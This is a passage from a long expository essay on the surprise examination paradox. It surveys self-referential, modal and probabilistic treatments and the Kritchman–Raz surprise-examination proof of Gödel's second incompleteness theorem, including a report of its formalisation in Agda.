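1. Suppose that F is true and D₁ is false. The first condition fails, so the second must hold, and D₂ is true. This proves "if F and not D₁, then D₂".
2. We have just proved that conditional, so it is provable. The second condition requires that it not be, so the second condition is false.
3. If F is true, the first condition must therefore hold, and D₁ is true. This proves "if F, then D₁".
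4. That conditional is provable too, so the first condition is also false.
5. Neither condition holds, so F is false.

Lines 1 and 2 correspond to eliminating the second day, and lines 3 and 4 to eliminating the first. The proof relies on the fact that if we can prove something, we can also prove that it is provable, by exhibiting the proof. It does not assume that the student remembers anything, or that whatever is provable is true. In *The Surprise Paradox*, Breitner (2025) checked the proof with Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. He remarks that D₁ and D₂ could be any statements.

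### Weaker announcements

Fitch thought that a teacher who announces a surprise exam usually means only that it will be a surprise if it comes before the last day. Ghari (2014), in *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics and the Surprise Test*, writes out this weaker announcement for two days. The only change is that the second condition drops the premise "not D₁" and requires only that "if F, then D₂" be unprovable. The exam can then fall on day 2 without surprising a student who has seen day 1 pass, as long as he could not have deduced the date from the announcement alone. Fitch called this version "apparently self-consistent".

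Kripke showed in a letter to Fitch that the weaker announcement, W, is also refutable. Suppose that "not W" is provable. A false statement implies everything, so "if W, then D₁" and "if W, then D₂" are both provable. Neither of W's conditions holds, so W is false. This proves that if "not W" is provable, then "not W" is true.

Kripke's argument then relies on a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. If arithmetic can prove that a particular statement is true if it is provable, then arithmetic can prove the statement itself. We have just shown that "not W" meets this condition, so "not W" is provable, and W is false.

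Kripke's argument works without eliminating the days in order, and it applies to any announcement that includes the claim that something cannot be deduced from it. Suppose a sealed envelope contains one of two versions of a test, and the teacher says, "It is version A or version B, and you cannot deduce from this announcement which it is." Kripke's argument refutes this announcement if we write it as a sentence of arithmetic in Fitch's way, even though it seems obviously true and the student has no last day from which to start eliminating.

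This happens because a student could deduce anything from a contradictory announcement. A teacher who says that the student cannot deduce something from her announcement therefore implies that it is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent announcement of this kind can imply its own consistency. A harmless remark about an envelope is also refutable, so F's refutability does not explain what is special about the surprise examination. Kritchman and Raz (2010), in *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, avoid this problem by not counting the exam as predicted if the student can deduce more than one day for it.

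Fitch also found a consistent version, G: "If this statement is deducible, then there will be exactly one exam, on day 1 or day 2, and its date will not be deducible from this statement." If G is not deducible, it is true, because its "if" clause is false. If G is deducible, the five-line argument shows that the part after "then" is false, so G is false. G is therefore true exactly when it is not deducible, so it is equivalent to the sentence Gödel used in his first incompleteness theorem. If arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

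But G is then true whether or not there is an exam. The teacher has avoided the contradiction by not promising an exam, so a student who hears G has no reason to revise for one.

Ghari's own solution keeps the original announcement and changes the definition of surprise. An exam is now a surprise if the student has no justification for believing that it will be on that day. He need not have a justification for everything that logic can prove, which blocks line 2 of the refutation. Ghari shows that the one-day and two-day announcements are then no longer refutable, using the example of a student who has no justification for believing anything and is therefore surprised by any exam. This proves the logical point, but the student in the original story is puzzling because he is so good at finding reasons.

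### How the teacher can still keep her word

The exam comes on Wednesday, nobody has predicted it, and everyone agrees that the teacher did as she said. Because a refutable statement cannot come true, many writers on the paradox rejected the whole deductive approach. They also objected that there would have been no puzzle if the teacher had planned the same exam in secret. They concluded that the trouble must come from her telling the class as well as from what she told them.

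Chow replies that the proof shows that the student has to interpret the teacher as asserting (c) to carry out his argument, not that she contradicted herself. If she had meant (c), her announcement would have been false, and it would have remained false after the exam. A weaker claim, such as that the students will be psychologically surprised, does come true on Wednesday, but the elimination argument does not follow from it.

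He answers the second objection by saying that speaking to the class changes what her words mean. "There will be a surprise exam" now means that there will be one even though she is telling them so. The self-reference in (c) is meant to capture this.

These two replies are hard to reconcile. If telling the class makes the teacher's words self-referential in the way that leads to (c), then she seems to have asserted (c), and her assertion was false. Chow can avoid this problem by distinguishing between what the student could deduce and what he will actually conclude. The teacher may mean that even after hearing her announcement, the student will not know the date on the eve of the exam. That claim takes into account the effect of telling him, but is not about which dates follow from her words.

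The distinction also explains how the exam can surprise someone who has followed Fitch's proof. Since (c) is contradictory, he can deduce from it that the exam is on Wednesday, that it is on Thursday, and that there is no exam. As Chapman and Butler pointed out, contradictory deductions are useless for prediction. On Tuesday evening he does not know that the exam is the next day, so it surprises him by the ordinary definition, although he could deduce its date from (c).

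But this establishes only what the student must not use as a premise. It leaves open whether he can believe the weaker claim on Sunday, and what he should believe on Thursday evening if there has been no exam. To answer those questions we have to go back to knowledge and belief, which Shaw's definition was meant to avoid.

### The paradox of the knower

In "A Paradox Regained" (1960), Kaplan and Montague turned the self-referential announcement into a genuine paradox. F is merely false, like any other refutable statement. Their one-day version, as Ghari gives it, adds a way for the announcement to be true after all. The teacher makes a statement that is true if either of these is the case:

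- the student knows the statement to be false;
- he will have a test tomorrow, but he cannot know this from the statement.

Without the first alternative, the student could refute the statement, and the argument would end there. The statement implies that he will have a test, and he can see that it implies this. He can therefore know from the statement that he will have a test, which contradicts the statement's claim that he can't.

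Suppose that the statement is true. Then he does not know that it is false, since only truths can be known. The second alternative must therefore hold, which means that he will have a test and cannot know this from the statement. But we have just derived from the statement that he will have a test, and he can do the same. So the statement is false. Now that he has proved this, he knows that the statement is false, and by the first alternative that makes it true.

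Kaplan and Montague found that they could leave out the test altogether. What remains is "This statement is known to be false", the paradox of the knower, which Ghari describes as the surprise test with zero days. (Thomas Bradwardine had discussed a version of it in the fourteenth century.) It has no teacher or week, only a sentence and three conditions on what counts as known:

- Factivity: if a sentence is known, it is true.
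- Known factivity: it is known that whatever is known is true.
- Closure: if one sentence can be proved from another, and the second is known, then the first is known too.

Gödel's method gives us a sentence N that is true exactly when its own negation is known. The contradiction takes four steps.

1. Suppose that N is true. Then "not N" is known, so by factivity N is false. Since N implies its own negation, N is false.
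2. Apart from logic and arithmetic, this argument used only factivity. We have therefore proved "not N" from factivity.
3. Factivity is known, so by closure "not N" is known.
4. But N is true exactly when "not N" is known. So N is true, which contradicts line 1.

Restricting closure does not avoid the contradiction because, as Chow points out, the paradox needs closure only for the conclusion of one proof that is written out in full. Anyone who has read lines 1 and 2 has followed that proof.

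The paradox arises when "known" is a predicate that applies to sentences, or to their numbers, as "true" does. *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* therefore classifies it, along with Montague's 1963 result about necessity, as a generalisation of Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. In earlier sections, K was an operator that we placed in front of a sentence, which does not by itself let a sentence refer to itself. But using an operator gives only partial protection. Ghari shows that adding self-referential sentences to a standard logic of factive knowledge makes the logic inconsistent.

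The same comparison explains why Fitch's sentence, F, is false while N is paradoxical. Provability in arithmetic does not satisfy the second condition, because by Löb's theorem a consistent arithmetic cannot prove that whatever it proves is true. Fitch's argument therefore shows that F is false, and nothing then implies that F is true.

The surprise examination and the knower also differ in what could count as a solution. The student can avoid the contradiction in the surprise examination by admitting that he does not know the announcement is true, or that he will not know it on the evening before the last possible day. This does not help with N, because the contradiction does not assume that anyone knows or believes N, and no time passes in which anyone could lose knowledge. N also has no counterpart to the exam on Wednesday, which seems to prove the teacher right. Chow regards the two paradoxes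 as distinct, and removed works that were only about the knower from his bibliography of the surprise examination.

One escape is to give up the second condition. Ghari reports that the philosopher Paul Égré proposed doing this with a logic in which a proof can use factivity, but not everything proved with its help counts as known. That stops the argument at line 3. Aldini and colleagues took a similar approach, but they had to imagine a teacher who might contradict herself, whereas here the contradiction itself is a reason to give something up.

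### A test that is certain and a test that is possible

Halpern and Moses (1986), in *Taken by surprise*, analyzed the examination using Gödel numbering and a fixed-point operator, which defines something in terms of itself. Like Fitch, they found that the announcement is contradictory on the full self-referential reading. By contrast, Dietzfelbinger (2026), in *Dismantling the Surprise Test "Paradox"*, claims to show for the first time, with mathematical precision, that the teacher can be telling the truth even when the announcement refers to itself and the students can use any mathematical proof.

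He gives the teacher six options: a test on one of the five days, or no test. The students know whatever they can prove from a set of axioms by propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". With only six options, a set of axioms amounts to a list of the options the students cannot rule out. A test is a surprise if the list includes both its day and a later option, with "no test" counted as the latest. The last option on the list can therefore never be a surprise.

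Dietzfelbinger finds five unjustified steps in the elimination argument. In the first, the students note that the teacher will choose a day if she is telling the truth, and conclude that "no test" is off the list. They are drawing a conclusion about what they can prove from a premise about her actual choice. If she has chosen Wednesday, "no test" can stay on the list without making her announcement false.

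The students make the same mistake with Friday, Thursday, Wednesday and Tuesday. Suppose that only Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday are on the list. A test on Monday or Tuesday would be a surprise, and one on Wednesday would not. If the teacher's promise of a surprise is true, she has not chosen Wednesday, but it does not follow that the students' axioms exclude Wednesday. Once Monday is the only day left, a surprise is already impossible, so no sixth step is needed. The students then also err by treating the contradiction they have reached as a proof that there will be no test.

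The distinction between what is true and what the students can prove is a good one, but the students in the story trust their teacher and use her announcement as a premise. If they are entitled to do so, they can immediately rule out "no test". Dietzfelbinger answers that they are not, because adding the whole announcement to their axioms makes the axioms contradictory. This is close to Quine's reply that the student does not know the announcement is true, and Dietzfelbinger cites Quine as the first to question the initial step.

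Dietzfelbinger then restates his solution in modal logic. Let σ be the statement that there is a surprise test. □σ means that σ is true in every case the students cannot rule out, and ◇σ means that it is true in at least one of them. He argues that the students take the announcement to mean □σ, but it conveys only ◇σ.

□σ leads to trouble because it requires every case on the list to be a surprise test. Each case would then need a later one on the list, and the last has none. ◇σ requires only that some case on the list have a later one.

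He defends the weaker reading with an example from chess. White says, "I will checkmate you in one move." She usually has other moves, and she is telling Black that at least one of her moves is checkmate. Black could have seen this from the board, and White will play such a move if she is rational. Similarly, a rational teacher will give a surprise test if she wants to and can. The students learn at most that she wants to give one.

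If the test is only promised, all six options stay open (a test on one of the five days, or no test). A test on any day would then be a surprise, even on Friday, because on Friday morning the students still cannot rule out that there will be no test. If a rule guarantees a test, "no test" is ruled out from the start, and the test can be a surprise on any day but Friday. Likewise, the surprise egg can be in any box but the last.

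But ◇σ is weaker than the teacher's promise of a test, because it would be true even if she never gave one. It was also true before she spoke, as Dietzfelbinger stresses. In his everyday version of the announcement, she therefore says that she *can* give a surprise test, whereas in the original she says that there *will* be one. To conclude that there will be a test, the students have to assume that she will act rationally. If they can still assume this on Friday morning, they will expect a test that day, and it will not surprise them. Otherwise, they have no assurance that there will be a test.

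The chess example does not remove this difficulty, because Black can see the board, whereas the students need their teacher to tell them what she intends.

One of Dietzfelbinger's examples shows how little students learn from the announcement on his reading. Suppose the teacher says there will be a surprise test and that it will be on Monday. He calculates that a Monday test is still a surprise, because the students cannot prove that she will give one. This agrees with Quine's treatment of the one-day case, in which the student cannot know everything he has been told. But if we read all announcements this way, a teacher who simply said "There is a test on Monday" would also have told her class only that a test on Monday was possible. Lyon's complaint against Quine, that people do learn about tests by being told, therefore applies here too.

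The contradiction in □σ does not force us to accept ◇σ instead. In Dietzfelbinger's model, the list only gets shorter as the days pass, so whatever the students can rule out on Sunday they can still rule out on Friday. This property is called retention. The student in the earlier two-day example does not retain everything, since "no test" is off his list on Sunday but back on it by the eve of the second day. He can therefore believe the teacher on Sunday when she says that there will be a test, and start revising.

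## A surprise-examination proof of Gödel's second theorem

Fitch used Gödel's methods to refute an announcement. In *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz instead turn the student's eliminations into a new proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. They then use the theorem to suggest where the student goes wrong.

The theorem is about systems of axioms that are strong enough for basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers, is one such system. ZFC, the theory of sets in which mathematicians can do nearly all their work, is a stronger one. Let T be any system of this kind. T is consistent if it contains no proof of a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Since Gödel had shown how to code proofs as numbers, "T is consistent" is itself a statement about numbers,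 and we can ask whether T proves it. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it does not, unless T is inconsistent. (An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency.)

Gödel's own proof used the sentence from his first theorem, "This statement has no proof in T". T proves that if T is consistent, this sentence is true. If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove the sentence and so be inconsistent. The new proof uses no sentence that refers to itself, which is why the Princeton mathematician Edward Nelson called it "stunning" in *Elements* (2015).

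### Numbers that no short program prints

The Kolmogorov complexity of a number is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints it and then stops. It depends on the programming language, so we fix one. A number written as a million sevens has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. Most numbers of that length have no such pattern, and there are too few short programs to print more than a small fraction of them.

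To prove that a number has low complexity, we only have to run a short program that prints it. Proving high complexity is harder, because we have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those run for a very long time or never stop. Gregory Chaitin showed that for every consistent T there is a bound L such that T does not prove, of any particular number, that its complexity is greater than L.

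1. Write a program that goes through all the proofs in T, one by one, until it finds a proof that some particular number has a complexity greater than L. The program prints that number and stops.
2. The program has to contain L, but writing L down takes only about log₂ L bits. Suppose that the rest of the program takes 20,000 bits, and choose L = 20,100. Writing this number takes 15 bits, so the whole program has 20,015 bits, which is less than L.
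3. If T proves any statement of the kind the program looks for, the program will eventually print a number, z. The complexity of z is then at most 20,015.
4. But the program printed z because T proves that its complexity is greater than 20,100. T also proves the opposite, since a record of the program's run amounts to a proof. So T is inconsistent.

Baez (2016), in *Surprises in Logic*, reports estimates of L. For one version of the programming language LISP, Chaitin put it at no more than 2,359 bits plus the length of a program that encodes the axioms. For Peano arithmetic and a more ordinary language, a programmer Baez asked guessed a few thousand bytes. If he is right, Peano arithmetic cannot prove, for any particular file, that printing it takes a program longer than a few thousand bytes, however large and disorderly the file is.

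### Raising the count

Fewer than 2ᴸ⁺¹ programs have L bits or fewer, so at least one number from 0 to 2ᴸ⁺¹ has complexity greater than L. Call such numbers hard, and let m be the number of hard numbers in this range.

The real range is enormous, so let us pretend there are only four programs of L bits or less and look at the five numbers from 0 to 4. Then m is between 1 and 5. Now assume that T proves its own consistency.

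1. There are five numbers and four short programs, so T proves that m is at least 1.
2. Suppose that m is exactly 1. The other four numbers have short programs, and T can prove this by running them. Since T has also proved that at least one of the five is hard, it can prove that the remaining number is hard. By Chaitin's theorem, no consistent system can do that. So if T is consistent, m is at least 2.
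3. We can carry out step 2 within T. Since T also proves that it is consistent, it proves that m is at least 2.
4. Suppose that m is exactly 2. T can prove that the other three numbers have short programs, and it has already proved that at least two of the five are hard, so it can prove that each of the remaining two is hard. Chaitin's theorem excludes this as well, so T proves that m is at least 3.
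5. By the same reasoning, T proves that m is at least 4, then 5, then 6. But there are only five numbers, so T is inconsistent.

Kritchman and Raz compare m to the day of the exam. If m = 1 corresponds to Friday, m = 2 to Thursday and so on back to Monday, the two arguments match closely.

| The student | The system T |
|---|---|
| The exam is on one of five days. | m is between 1 and 5. |
| By Thursday evening, four days have passed without an exam. | If m = 1, T can prove that four numbers have short programs. |
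| Only Friday is left, so he would know the day. | Only one number is left, so T could prove that it is hard. |
| The exam is a surprise, so it is not on Friday. | T is consistent, so m is not 1. |
| On Wednesday evening he still knows that Friday is out, so he rules out Thursday. | T has proved that m is at least 2, so it can exclude m = 2. |

The consistency of T takes the place of the teacher's promise of a surprise. Together with Chaitin's theorem, it implies that some of the numbers are hard but that T can never prove that any particular one is hard. If T is consistent, m is also greater than any lower bound T proves for it. For example, if T proved that m is at least 2 and m were exactly 2, T could identify both hard numbers.

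Without a proof of consistency, the argument stops at step 3. T proves only that m is at least 2 if T is consistent, but step 4 requires this unconditionally. We could add the consistency of T as an axiom, and the resulting stronger system would prove that m is at least 2. But to prove that m is at least 3, we would need the consistency of the stronger system, which it cannot prove either, so we would have to add another axiom. (L must also be large enough for the stronger systems.) Each increase in this lower bound requires another assumption of consistency, just as each extra day requires the student to have another layer of knowledge about his own knowledge.

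Nelson tried to get round this in 2011, when he announced that Peano arithmetic was inconsistent. *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic* (Baez, 2011) contains the announcement and the discussion that followed. Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but for any fixed limit on the complexity of the formulas in a proof, it can prove that no proof within the limit leads to a contradiction. Nelson hoped that these partial results would be enough for the eliminations. Terence Tao objected that they would not be, because of Chaitin's search program. If the program examines all proofs, it may stop at one beyond the limit, and then a contradiction follows only if we assume that the whole system is consistent. If it examines only proofs within the limit, it has to contain the limit. The argument uses more than 2ᴸ different limits, and some of them take more than L bits to write down, so the program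 is no longer short. Four days after Baez's post, Nelson accepted the objection, which Daniel Tausk had made independently, and withdrew his claim in *inconsistency of P* (Nelson, 2011).

### What the student cannot prove

Kritchman and Raz then return to the surprise examination. The deductive version of the announcement is contradictory, so the student can prove from it that the exam falls on any given day. This does not count as knowing the day on their definition, which requires that he can prove the exam falls on that day and cannot prove that it falls on any other. The revised announcement, R, says that there will be an exam on one of the five days and that the night before, he will not know, in this sense, which day it falls on.

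Suppose there has been no exam by Thursday evening. The student can prove from R that the exam is on Friday. To show that it would not be a surprise, he must also show that he cannot prove that the exam is on any other day, which means showing that T and R together are consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, he cannot prove this from T and R unless they are inconsistent. So he can prove only that *if* his assumptions are consistent, the exam is not on Friday. To rule out Thursday, he would first have to rule out Friday unconditionally, so the elimination stops here, just as the count stopped at 2. Kritchman and Raz conclude that if the students believe their assumptions are consistent, the exam cannot be on Friday, but it can be on any other day.

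R has an advantage over Fitch's sentence, because it is consistent if T is. If R led to a contradiction, the student could prove from it, for every day, that the exam is on that day. He would then never know the day in the revised sense, so R would amount to the claim that there will be an exam that week, which is not contradictory. So the teacher can assert R and keep her word if she gives the exam before Friday.

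### Proof and knowledge of consistency

The second theorem limits what a system can prove about itself, but people can still have other reasons to think the system is consistent. In *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, Chow (2018) recalls that Vladimir Voevodsky seriously suspected that someone might find a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, and that Nelson still called its consistency an open problem after withdrawing his proof. Chow expects many mathematicians to find such claims bewildering. One reason for confidence is Gerhard Gentzen's consistency proof, which uses a weaker arithmetic and a strong induction principle. Baez points out that this combination is neither stronger nor weaker than Peano arithmetic, so Gentzen did not simply assume more than he set out to prove. But anyone who doubts the induction principle can still doubt the conclusion.

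The student can establish the consistency of his assumptions more easily, without proving it from the assumptions themselves. If he knows that the announcement and his other assumptions are true, he can infer that they are consistent, because true statements never contradict one another.

Suppose that by Wednesday evening there has been no exam, and the student knows that his assumptions are consistent. He can rule out Friday, so he knows that the exam is on Thursday, and by the ordinary definition it is no surprise. Kritchman and Raz count it as a surprise only because he cannot derive the date from R alone and must also use his knowledge that his assumptions are consistent. We could add their consistency to the premises he is allowed to use, but he could then trust the enlarged set too, and the same problem would arise.

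Their solution therefore works for a student confined to a fixed system of proof. It leaves open whether an ordinary student will still know on Wednesday that the announcement is true, and the second theorem doesn't help answer that question.

A reader's comment on Computational Complexity's *Interesting Math related to the Unexpected Hanging Paradox* (2011) suggests extending the idea from proof to knowledge by having the student give up the assumption that he knows that whatever he knows is true. Aldini, Alexander and Graziani developed a solution of this kind, which has the difficulties described earlier. The analogy is also weaker than it looks. Gödel proved that a consistent system cannot establish its own consistency, whereas most people would say they know that nobody can know a falsehood. The paradox of the knower gives a reason to doubt this, but it depends on a self-referential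 sentence, unlike the student's argument.

The one-day week is a harder test because there is no other day the student could prove the exam falls on, so the clause that Kritchman and Raz added has no effect and the announcement is contradictory again. One repair is to require consistency explicitly, so that he counts as knowing the day only if he can prove it and his assumptions are consistent. He can then prove from the announcement that there is an exam tomorrow, and also that there is none if his assumptions are consistent. His assumptions therefore imply that they are inconsistent.

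The repaired announcement is consistent if T is, by the same argument as for R, but it is false. The student can prove which day the exam is on, and his assumptions are in fact consistent, so on this definition he knows the day. In Quine's one-day case, however, the judge may well be right, because the prisoner does not know that he will be hanged. The four-line proof explains this case without reference to consistency.

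The same difficulty affects Friday in a longer week. R includes the claim that there will be an exam, and the student may always use R as a premise, so an exam on the last day can never be a surprise. This is right for an egg in the last box but not for an exam that is only promised, because on Thursday evening the student may doubt that there will be an exam, and no definition based on what he can prove from R reflects that doubt.

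### The proof in Agda and the heap

The step from the count to the theorem is short enough to check by hand, but a complete proof also has to represent computer programs and their runs inside T. Coquand (2026), in *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem*, reports that Anthropic's language model Claude wrote such a proof in Agda, a program that checks every step. The system is basic recursive arithmetic, a weak arithmetic due to Church with no symbols for "every" or "some". Coquand directed the work and wrote none of the code. When Claude could not work out how to bound the number of steps a program would take, Coquand suggested a known method, and Claude completed the argument. Claude also wrote the technical half of the report, which Coquand reviewed.

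A proof checker guarantees that a proof establishes its conclusion, but someone still has to check that the conclusion is the intended one. *Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (Coquand, 2026) describes an earlier project in which Claude proved a statement that looked like Gödel's theorem but had little to do with it. The proof relied on a function meant to list the theorems of T. Its specification required it to list all of them but allowed it to list other formulas too. "This function never produces 0 = 1" therefore did not mean that T is consistent, and the supposed theorem was trivial. The final version, about 50,000 lines long, corrects this, and the surprise-examination proof uses the same framework.

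The Agda proof goes through a series of stages instead of counting the hard numbers. It takes the numbers from 0 to N, where N is large enough that short programs cannot print them all. Stage r is the claim that at least one of the numbers from r to N is hard. Stage 0 follows because there are too few short programs, and each later stage follows from the one before it in six steps.

1. By stage r, if all the numbers from r + 1 to N have short programs, then r is hard.
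2. T proves that it has a proof of step 1.
3. So if T can also prove that those numbers have short programs, it can prove that r is hard.
4. If they do have short programs, T can prove it by running them.
5. T can then prove that r is hard, and Chaitin's argument turns that proof into a proof of 0 = 1.
6. But T is consistent, so there is no such proof. The numbers from r + 1 to N therefore do not all have short programs, which is stage r + 1.

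The proof does not use consistency until step 6. Chaitin's theorem usually assumes consistency, but the version in step 5 does not, because it is only a method for converting one proof into another. At the end, T proves that N itself is hard, and one last use of consistency gives the contradiction.

Coquand thinks that in this form the argument is closer to the paradox of the heap, or sorites, than to the surprise examination. If you take one grain of sand from a heap, you still have a heap, so if you keep doing this you should still have a heap when no sand is left. In the proof, the numbers from 0 to N correspond to the grains, and each stage removes one. Others had already connected the heap with the examination itself, and Chow lists papers on the connection from 1973 onwards, including one by Williamson.

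The proof does resemble the paradox of the heap, but it has a sharp boundary, whereas it is hard to believe that there is an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being one. Let q be the largest hard number in the range. Stage q is true and stage q + 1 is false. If T is consistent, it cannot prove stage q, because it could then use stage q to prove that q is hard.

Every stage of Coquand's argument after the first uses the same assumption, that T proves its own consistency, and without it we cannot remove even the first grain. The student, by contrast, needs stronger assumptions for each further day he rules out, so he may be entitled to the first elimination but not the second. This makes his argument more like the heap than Coquand's is.

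## Surprise as a matter of probability

In the proofs so far, the student either knows something or does not. Real students are usually more or less sure, and a student who is nearly sure that the exam will not be on Friday has not ruled Friday out. We can allow for this by redefining surprise, so that an exam counts as a surprise if, on the morning it takes place, the student considered an exam that day improbable.

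Suppose a teacher must give one exam in a five-day week and draws the day by lot, and the student knows this. On Monday morning the chance of an exam that day is 1/5. If Monday passes without one, four equally likely days remain, so the chance on Tuesday is 1/4. If there is still no exam, the chance rises to 1/3 on Wednesday, 1/2 on Thursday and 1 on Friday. If a chance of 1/2 or less makes an exam surprising, the teacher fails to surprise the student only when she draws Friday, which has a probability of 1/5.

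### What the teacher can guarantee

The teacher can fail less often by making the later days less likely. Suppose the week has n days, and an exam counts as surprising if the student gave it a probability of at most t, where t is less than 1. The student knows how the teacher picks the day but not which day she picked.

1. If no exam has taken place before the last morning, the student is certain that it will be that day. An exam on the last day is therefore never a surprise.
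2. For an exam on an earlier day to be a surprise, its chance that morning must be at most t. The chance that the day passes without an exam is then at least 1 − t.
3. There are n − 1 earlier days, so the last day must keep a probability of at least (1 − t)^(n − 1).

The teacher gains nothing by raising the probability of an exam above t on an earlier morning, because none of the exams she gave that day would be a surprise, and some would have been if she had waited.

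For t = 0.5 and five days, the minimum probability of failure is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, or one week in sixteen. She can achieve it by tossing a fair coin each morning from Monday to Thursday and giving the exam at the first heads, or on Friday if there are none. With a stricter threshold of t = 0.1, she fails about two weeks in three. She then needs a term of thirty days to bring the risk below 5 per cent, and even longer terms never reduce it to zero.

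The threshold for surprise matters a great deal. In *Resolution of the Surprise Examination Paradox*, DeFigueiredo (2007) counts an exam as a surprise whenever the student is not certain it will come that day. The teacher can then give the last day a probability of 1/100, divide the rest equally among the other days, and surprise the student 99 times in 100. But in a five-day week, a student who has had no exam by Thursday morning would be 96 per cent sure of having one that day, and it would still count as a surprise.

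The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2013) suggests counting an exam as surprising if its probability is below 0.1, and allowing the teacher to assert something if its probability is at least 0.9. With these cutoffs, a teacher who picks the day at random can announce a surprise exam only if the term has at least 100 days, because an exam on any of the last ten days would not be surprising. If she instead keeps the chance of an exam each morning just below 0.1, 23 days are enough.

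### Expecting an exam on a day when one does not expect it

Kim and Vasudevan apply similar reasoning to the student's beliefs. The probabilities measure the student's confidence, and the teacher need not choose the day at random. The student expects something if he gives it a probability above some threshold greater than 1/2. He accepts the announcement if he expects to receive the exam on a day when he will expect not to receive it. The thresholds for surprise and for acceptance can differ, and both depend on how strictly he takes the teacher to be speaking.

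This definition of surprise requires more than ignorance. People aren't surprised when a fair coin lands heads, even though they didn't know it would. Kim and Vasudevan take an example from Ned Hall's "How to Set a Surprise Exam" (1999), in which a student gives an exam a probability of 0.31 on each of the first three days, 0.062 on the fourth and 0.007 on the fifth, with a probability of 0.001 that there is no exam at all. If there has been no exam by Wednesday morning, he is 82 per cent sure of one that day. If knowledge requires a probability of 0.99, he does not know that the exam is coming, but he expects it, so for Kim and Vasudevan it is no surprise.

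They also prove a version of the elimination argument. Suppose that the student gives a surprise exam a probability of 1.

1. If he gave an exam on the last day any positive probability, he would have to consider what he would think that morning. Since updating on new evidence cannot lower a probability of 1, he would still be certain of an exam, and it would not surprise him.
2. He is certain of a surprise, so he must give the last day a probability of 0.
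3. The day before is now the last possible one, and the same reasoning reduces its probability to 0. This continues back to the first day, until no day is left for the exam of which he was certain.

At any lower probability, the argument stops at step 2. Suppose the student is certain of an exam in a five-day week and gives it a chance of 0.4 on each of the first four mornings, if it has not taken place yet. The last day then has a probability of about 0.13, so on Monday morning he is 87 per cent confident of a surprise. If the days pass without an exam, his confidence falls to 78 per cent on Tuesday, 64 on Wednesday, 40 on Thursday and 0 on Friday. He accepts the announcement on Monday and has stopped accepting it by Thursday, although he has forgotten nothing and has updated his beliefs correctly each morning. (He also obeys the reflection principle, which requires his confidence now to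 equal the average of what he expects it to be later, because an early exam would raise it to 100 per cent.)

This makes Sorensen's solution easier to accept. The searcher with three boxes had to rule out the third and later readmit it, which is odd. A searcher who gives the boxes probabilities of 0.4, 0.24 and 0.36 doesn't have to do that. At the start he thinks the third box is 64 per cent likely to be empty. After finding nothing in the first box, he thinks the third is 60 per cent likely to have the egg.

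The thresholds also agree with the earlier results about who can know the announcement. In a one-day week, the student cannot accept it, whatever the probabilities. Two boxes are also too few. An egg in the second box cannot be a surprise, so a searcher who accepts the announcement must expect the egg in the first box, and then finding it there would not be a surprise either. Three boxes are enough, as the example shows.

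Kim and Vasudevan show that in a two-day week, the student can accept the announcement of a surprise exam if he gives a probability of 0.45 to an exam on day 1, 0.1 to an exam on day 2, and 0.45 to no exam. But he cannot accept it if he is at least 75 per cent sure that there will be an exam. To show that this much doubt can be reasonable, they imagine a teacher who scans the student's brain each morning and gives the exam only if the scan shows that he does not expect it. Any exam would then be a surprise, so the student could be no surer of an exam than of a surprise exam.

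With more days, he can take the announcement more strictly. If a surprise requires him to be at least α sure that there will be no exam that day, he can be at most 1 − α^N confident of a surprise exam in N days. This is the random teacher's formula with t = 1 − α and one more factor, because the week may now end without an exam. He reaches that maximum only if every morning, including the last, he thinks the chance of an exam that day is 1 − α. An exam on any day would then be a surprise, and his only doubt is whether there will be one. For α = 0.75 and five days, he thinks the probability of having no exam is about 0.24.

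Hall argued that the last day should have a low probability because a teacher who waited that long would be deceiving the student. Kim and Vasudevan object that the teacher may not choose the day. The principal might decide each morning, or someone might toss a weighted coin, and then nobody is being dishonest if the exam falls on the last day.

A drawback of their solution is that closure fails for accepted claims, even when the student has carried out a simple deduction correctly. They explain this by comparison with the preface paradox, in which the author of a long book believes each claim in it but writes in the preface that it is bound to contain mistakes. In a six-day week with equally likely days, the student similarly expects on Sunday that there will be no exam on Monday, none on Tuesday, and so on, yet he is certain that there will be an exam. He therefore cannot combine these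 six expectations into the conclusion that there will be no exam.

Kim and Vasudevan think the student mistakenly assumes that accepting the announcement means accepting that he will always accept it. They acknowledge that this mistake can be found without probability, and other writers have found it that way. Probability adds an account of a student who believes his teacher without making that assumption.

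### The most surprise on average

Surprise can also be measured by degree instead of by a threshold. Chow reports an unpublished idea of Karl Narveson's, about a teacher who gives a quiz every week and wants it to be as surprising as possible on average. Narveson measures surprise as the engineer Claude Shannon measured information, by the negative logarithm of the probability. The probability here is the chance of a quiz that morning, given that there has been none so far that week. With base 2 logarithms, an event with a probability of 1/2 has 1 bit of surprise, one with a probability of 1/4 has 2 bits, and a certain event has none.

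The best chance for each day can be found by working back from the last. Let V be the largest average surprise that she can get from the remaining days if today passes without a quiz, and let q be the chance of a quiz today. It is simplest to use natural logarithms, which change only the units. The average surprise from today onwards is then

−q ln q + (1 − q)V.

The average surprise is largest when −ln q − 1 − V = 0, so q = e^(−1 − V). It then equals V + q, which becomes V for the day before.

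On the last day the quiz is certain, so V is 0. The best chance on Thursday is therefore e⁻¹, or 0.368. Adding each day's chance to V and repeating the calculation for the day before gives 0.255 for Wednesday, 0.197 for Tuesday and 0.162 for Monday. Chow writes the same recursion as qₙ = exp(sₙ₋₁ − 1) and sₙ = sₙ₋₁ − qₙ, where s₀ = 0, n is the number of days left after today, and s is −V. Seen from Sunday, the probabilities for Monday to Friday are 0.1620, 0.1654, 0.1713, 0.1844 and 0.3169.

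The table compares Narveson's teacher with the two described earlier. The figure in brackets is the chance that the exam is that day, given that there has been none by that morning.

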